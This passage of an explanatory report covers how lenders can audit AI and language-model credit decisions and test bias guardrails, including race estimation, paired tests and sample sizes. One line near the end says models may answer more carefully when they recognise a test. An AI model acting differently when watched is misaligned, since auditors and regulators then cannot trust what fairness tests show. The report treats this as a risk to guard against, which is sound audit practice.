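Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers on the platform, but the higher price did not fully cover the higher losses on their loans, so relative to risk they paid less than other racial groups. Comparing only the prices would wrongly suggest that the platform overcharged them. Women paid almost the same as men but defaulted less, so the platform overcharged them relative to men.

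The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the results. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so the platform aimed to earn more from them than from most other groups, but it earned less.

Coots and colleagues attributed the differences at least partly to the errors described earlier, which they found in their own version of the platform's risk model. They didn't have the platform's scores, so they also checked its actual prices. Among borrowers with the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women less often than men. This pattern supports their explanation, and a regulator could repeat the check without access to the lender's model.

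A simulated correction, which added estimated race and sex to the model, brought predicted default rates into line with actual rates in every group. The table shows how approvals and prices would change, in percentage points.

| Applicants | Approval rate | Average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |

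Women would benefit mainly through more approvals. Their average APR might stay the same because the newly approved women would be riskier, which would offset lower rates for those the platform already approved. The correction would make prices match risk more closely but widen the approval gap for Black applicants.

This is strong evidence about one lender's prices but little evidence about its approvals. If the platform had rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, the returns would have looked normal. The loans also ran through the pandemic, when job losses and government support could have affected some groups' repayments more than others. But the results for Black borrowers fit Bakker and colleagues' finding that credit scores underestimate this group's risk, so the pattern is probably not unique to this platform.

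### When nobody recorded the applicant's race

Auditors often lack data on race, even for mortgages. Race was missing for 13% of the applications in Bhutta and colleagues' sample. Lenders denied 15% of those applications, nearly twice the rate for White applicants, so leaving out applications with no recorded race could distort an audit.

Auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula:

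P(race, given surname and area) ∝ P(surname, given race) × P(race, given area)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 10 in 10,000 Black people and 2.5 in 10,000 White people have a certain surname. In an area that is 20% Black and 80% White, the two products are equal, so someone with that surname has a 50% chance of being Black. In an area that is 60% Black and 40% White, the chance is 86%.

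*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of someone named Diaz in ZIP code 90403. The method estimates an 81% chance that the person is Hispanic and a 13% chance that they are White.

BISG uses data from the US census, which often undercounts minority groups and omits many of their rarer surnames from its lists. The method also assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. That would be wrong if, for example, Hispanic families with a certain surname mostly lived in one part of a city.

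Even perfectly accurate estimates of the probability that an applicant is Black or White can distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose 1,000 people from one neighbourhood apply for loans. Half have surnames that indicate an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being White, and the other half have the reverse. If the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, it approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. The gap between the two halves is 12 percentage points, while the gap between Black and White applicants is 20.

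An auditor who counts each person partly in each group would estimate these approval rates:

Black: 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 76% = 66.4%

White: 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 76% = 73.6%

The measured gap is 7.2 points, but the true gap is 20. Each group's estimate includes decisions about people from the other group, which brings the two rates closer together.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) reports that BISG generally understates disparities, and proposes a correction that uses differences between surnames. In the example, the two halves differ by 60 points in their share of Black applicants and by 12 points in their approval rate, so the corrected gap is 12 / 0.60 = 20 points. In a test on North Carolina voter records, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

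The correction assumes that surname does not affect the decision among people with the same race, area and other recorded traits. A language model whose decisions depend on names could violate this assumption. If the lender's decisions in the example depended only on surname, the true racial gap would be 7.2 points, but the correction would wrongly put it at 20.

The platform that Coots and colleagues audited also estimated race with BISG and sex from first names. It could not estimate race for about 15% of borrowers or sex for 17%. The results were similar when the researchers assigned each person to their most likely group instead of counting them partly in several. But this check does not remove errors in the estimates, so loans to Black borrowers may have been even less profitable relative to other loans than the audit suggests.

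## How can one tell whether a guardrail has worked?

An audit of lending outcomes can't separate the guardrail's effect from the effects of the model and the staff. To separate them, a lender needs to know what it would have decided without the guardrail. This is easier to find out for a guardrail than for most other remedies, because the lender can store the model's original answer next to the final decision.

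### Choosing the measure before looking

The lender should first write down the harm it wants to reduce, because different harms need different measures. To check whether names affect decisions, it can count how often a counterfactual pair gets different answers. If it is concerned that good borrowers in one group can't get loans, it should measure equal opportunity. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, how long the test will run, how small a gap counts as success and how much harm to other applicants it will accept.

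A lender that chooses how to measure success after adding a guardrail can usually find a measure that improved. In the earlier example of two groups, a guardrail that denied 100 more people in group A would succeed if judged by error rates, but it would widen the gap in default rates among approved borrowers from 6.6 to 8.4 percentage points.

### Comparing decisions on the same applications

For each application, the lender should record the model's answer, anything the guardrail changed, and the final decision, price and reasons. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* points out that vendors' systems may not keep prompts and outputs by default, so the lender may have to arrange for them to be saved before the test starts.

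Without a log of what the model alone would have decided, a change in who applies can look like an effect of the guardrail. Suppose the approval gap was 22 points last year and 16 points this year, after the lender added a guardrail. If the log shows that the model alone would have produced a gap of 17 points this year, the guardrail narrowed the gap by only 1 point. The other 5 points came from changes in the applicants or the model.

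Vohra and Ravikiran found this kind of error in their own work. One rewording of their instructions seemed to lower the ratings of job applicants with Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But they had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

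A log can't show how the guardrail changes people's behaviour. Underwriters might check files less carefully because they expect the guardrail to catch mistakes. To measure that, the lender could send a random half of its applications through the guardrail and compare the two halves.

The lender should also look at combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. Suppose it approves 78% of White applicants, 70% of Black men and 70% of Black women, and equal numbers of Black men and women apply. If the guardrail raises the approval rate for Black men to 86% and leaves the rate for Black women unchanged, the overall racial gap disappears, but Black women are still 8 points behind White applicants.

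### How many applications a test needs

Small gaps take far more data to detect than large ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates in two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed from each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test would show a difference one time in 20 if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five.

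| Approval rates | Gap | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 78% and 56% | 22 points | 68 |
| 78% and 74% | 4 points | about 1,800 |
| 78% and 77% | 1 point | about 27,000 |

The lender needs more applications to detect the 4-point gap when the groups differ in size: over 10,000 if only one applicant in ten belongs to the smaller group, compared with about 3,600 if the groups are equal. A small lender may therefore need years of data to check for a gap affecting people who share several traits, such as Black women over 62.

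Paired tests need much less data because both decisions concern the same file, so differences in income and credit history cancel out. Only the pairs with different answers carry information. If d is the share of such pairs and g is the gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Suppose a model favours the White version in 5% of pairs and the Black version in 1%. The test needs about 290 pairs to detect this gap of 4 percentage points. If a more erratic model favours the White version in 12% of pairs and the Black version in 8%, the gap is the same, but the test needs about 970 pairs.

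A lender also needs fewer applications to test a guardrail if it compares decisions with and without the guardrail for the same applicants. Suppose the guardrail halves the 22-point gap by turning denials into approvals for 11% of group B. The lender would need about 2,100 applications to detect the change if it compared different applicants before and after adding the guardrail, but only about 130 if it recorded both decisions for each applicant.

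### What a result of "no difference" can claim

A test with 68 applicants per group would miss a 4-percentage-point gap in approval rates more than nine times in ten. If the test finds no gap, the lender can say that a 22-point gap is unlikely, but not that it treats the groups equally. Reporting the largest gap consistent with the data is more useful than reporting that the test found none.

In the Bank of England researchers' test, Gemma-3 favoured the White name in 12 of the 1,500 pairs and the Black name in 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about five times in six. The 95% confidence interval for the approval gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.75 points in favour of White names. The test is therefore good evidence against a 1-point penalty on files like those, but it cannot rule out a penalty of half a point.

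In an equivalence test, the researcher first declares how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the data exclude gaps of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran set a margin of 0.067 places for rankings of job applicants, based on the largest gap in an earlier study. Their original data could not exclude a penalty that large for Black names. After 3,000 more ranking requests, they could exclude any penalty above 0.052 places. They disclosed that they had added these requests after seeing the first result, and kept them apart from their main analysis. They did not add requests for the lending rankings, where a penalty of 0.067 places could still have gone unnoticed.

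### Planting a known bias

A lender can check its bias test by adding a bias of known size to past decisions and seeing whether the test detects it. It might first shuffle the group labels to remove any real gap, then lower one group's approval rate from 78% to 74% by changing random approvals to denials. If it repeats this 200 times with about 1,800 applicants per group, the test should detect the gap about 160 times. With 500 per group, the test would detect the gap only about 63 times.

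The lender can also use the shuffled labels to check the test before planting anything. No real gap exists at that point, so a test that detects one much more than 5% of the time is faulty. Vohra and Ravikiran included a similar placebo, comparing made-up groups whose names all signalled the same race and sex.

When a test is checked with planted bias, the size and place of that bias matter. The planted gaps that were reliably recovered were much larger than the gaps researchers were arguing about, and all of them were in medical triage rankings, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive the lending test was.

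To test the guardrail itself, the lender has to plant bias before the guardrail acts, because changing recorded decisions tests only the analysis. It could make a copy of its credit model that deducts 20 points from every score in certain postcodes, then run old applications through the copy and the guardrail without affecting any real applicant. A text filter or a check that swaps names would let the biased denials through, but a program that tracks approval rates by group might detect them if enough of the people in those postcodes belong to one group.

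### Where the harm can go

A guardrail can meet its target while the harm moves to a part of the lending process that nobody measures. A target of equal approval rates is especially easy to meet this way. Suppose a lender equalises the rates by approving 220 more of group B's 1,000 applicants, but offers those 220 such high interest rates that only 40 accept. If everyone else who is approved accepts, both groups have an approval rate of 78%, but only 60% of group B's applicants end up with a loan.

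| Where the harm can move | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Interest rates and fees | The full cost of the loan for applicants with similar risk, and the share who accept the offer |
| Loan size | The amount offered as a share of the amount requested |
| Denial reasons | The number of reasons, how often they are vague, and how often the file contradicts them |
| Delays | Days until a decision, requests for more documents, and the share of applications withdrawn or left incomplete |
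| Who applies | People reached per dollar of advertising, and the share of enquiries that become applications |

The lender could combine several outcomes in one measure, such as the share of applicants who receive at least 90% of the amount they requested, at a rate their risk justifies, within 30 days. This would reveal a shift from denials to high prices, small loans or delays, but not a change in who applies.

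Denial reasons need a separate check. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, so a guardrail that compared only decisions would have passed it. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. For Asian neighbourhoods there, it cited unverifiable information in 29% of minority versions and 14% of White versions.

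Guardrails can also cause delays. If a lender holds suspicious denials for human review, and most of those denials are for group B applicants, that group will wait longest for an answer.

The clearest field evidence of such side effects comes from advertising, which affects who applies. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people on a fixed budget.

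The settlement's measure made the side effects easy to miss. It counts how many times an ad appears instead of how many people see it, so 1,000 people who each see an ad once count the same as 200 people who each see it five times. It also lets Meta close a gap by showing the ad less to the group that was seeing it more. The side effects were avoidable, since the researchers tested another method that increased exposure in every group at a lower cost.

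### Following the loans and repeating the test

The lender should track repayment separately for people it approved only because of the guardrail. In the earlier example, the lender used scores to choose 220 extra borrowers in group B, of whom 76 would repay. That is a repayment rate of 35%, with a margin of error of about 6 points for a sample of that size, and it is far below the 75% the lender needs to break even.

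Any claim about equal opportunity also depends on how many of the people still denied loans would have repaid them. The lender should claim success only if the gap between groups narrows under a range of assumptions about that number, from very few to nearly all.

A guardrail that works today may fail after the model changes, and a model can change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4 Turbo did. A lender can keep a fixed set of test applications and rerun it whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt or the guardrail. It should add new applications each time, since developers may otherwise tune the system to the old ones.

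### Other causes of a false verdict

Testing many groups and outcomes produces false alarms. If a lender makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists. With that many comparisons, it may also find an "improvement" that the guardrail did not cause.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit false positives when making several comparisons, as did Agarwal and colleagues. The correction sorts the p-values (the chance of a result at least that extreme if no real difference exists) from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, their limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The last p-value within its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. P-values of 0.4%, 1.8%, 3.5%, 20% and 60% would therefore leave two significant findings, instead of the three below 5%. The correction also makes real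 harm harder to detect, so a lender should probably retest a suspicious result on new applications before dismissing it.

Errors in estimated race can make a guardrail look better than it is, especially if the lender uses the same estimates to run the guardrail and to judge it. They also mean the lender needs more data. In the earlier example, mislabelling 20% of each group made a gap of 22 points look like 13, which takes nearly three times as many applicants to detect. The lender can check its estimates against mortgage applications, where many applicants state their race.

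Models may also answer more carefully when they recognise a test. Sending ordinary-looking test files one at a time, mixed in with real applications, reduces this risk. Analysing the log of real decisions avoids it altogether.

### What regulators and mortgage companies ask for

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on monitoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and checking whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Banks should do the same for models they buy from vendors. When performance falls outside a bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

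This resembles the test described above, but the guidance is a weak basis for requiring one. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a racial gap may cost the bank nothing. It also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so a bank could follow the guidance closely for its credit model without applying it to a guardrail made of a language model or a list of fixed rules. The guidance does say that banks should choose suitable controls for systems it does not cover.

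*Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to a violation of law. The notice also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

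Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have more leverage, because lenders that want to sell them mortgages must follow their rules. Fannie Mae's letter *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), as issued in April, requires written policies, a review at least once a year and equally protective oversight of vendors. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must disclose what AI it uses, why, and with what safeguards. The April version does not specifically require a test for bias. Fannie Mae updated the letter in October, so the current requirements may differ.

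Freddie Mac's *Selling Updates* (2025) announced a stricter framework that took effect in March 2026. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a law firm's summary of both sets of rules, reports that Freddie Mac requires ongoing monitoring for bias and declining performance, as well as regular internal and external audits. The audit standards it names, NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, concern information security, so a lender could pass those audits without anyone comparing its approval rates by race. The summary mentions no particular fairness measure or acceptable gap.

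According to Best Law Firms, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has warned about model drift, in which a system that was compliant at launch later develops bias. Lenders therefore have good reason to repeat tests, but they still have to choose the measures and limits themselves.

### Evidence from working lenders

No public study appears to have measured how an output guardrail changed disparities at a working lender. The tests of fairness shields used standard datasets, and the tests of fairness instructions used language models that were not making real loans.

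The monitoring of Upstart came closest to testing whether a guardrail worked, although it concerned changes to the model rather than its outputs. After Upstart changed its model partway through the analysis, the monitor, Relman Colfax, asked the company to apply the same methods to the current model and to later updates. Upstart eventually proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities. According to Upstart, the monitor did not validate that claim. The monitoring therefore ended after more than three years without an independent measurement of whether the company's preferred remedy worked.
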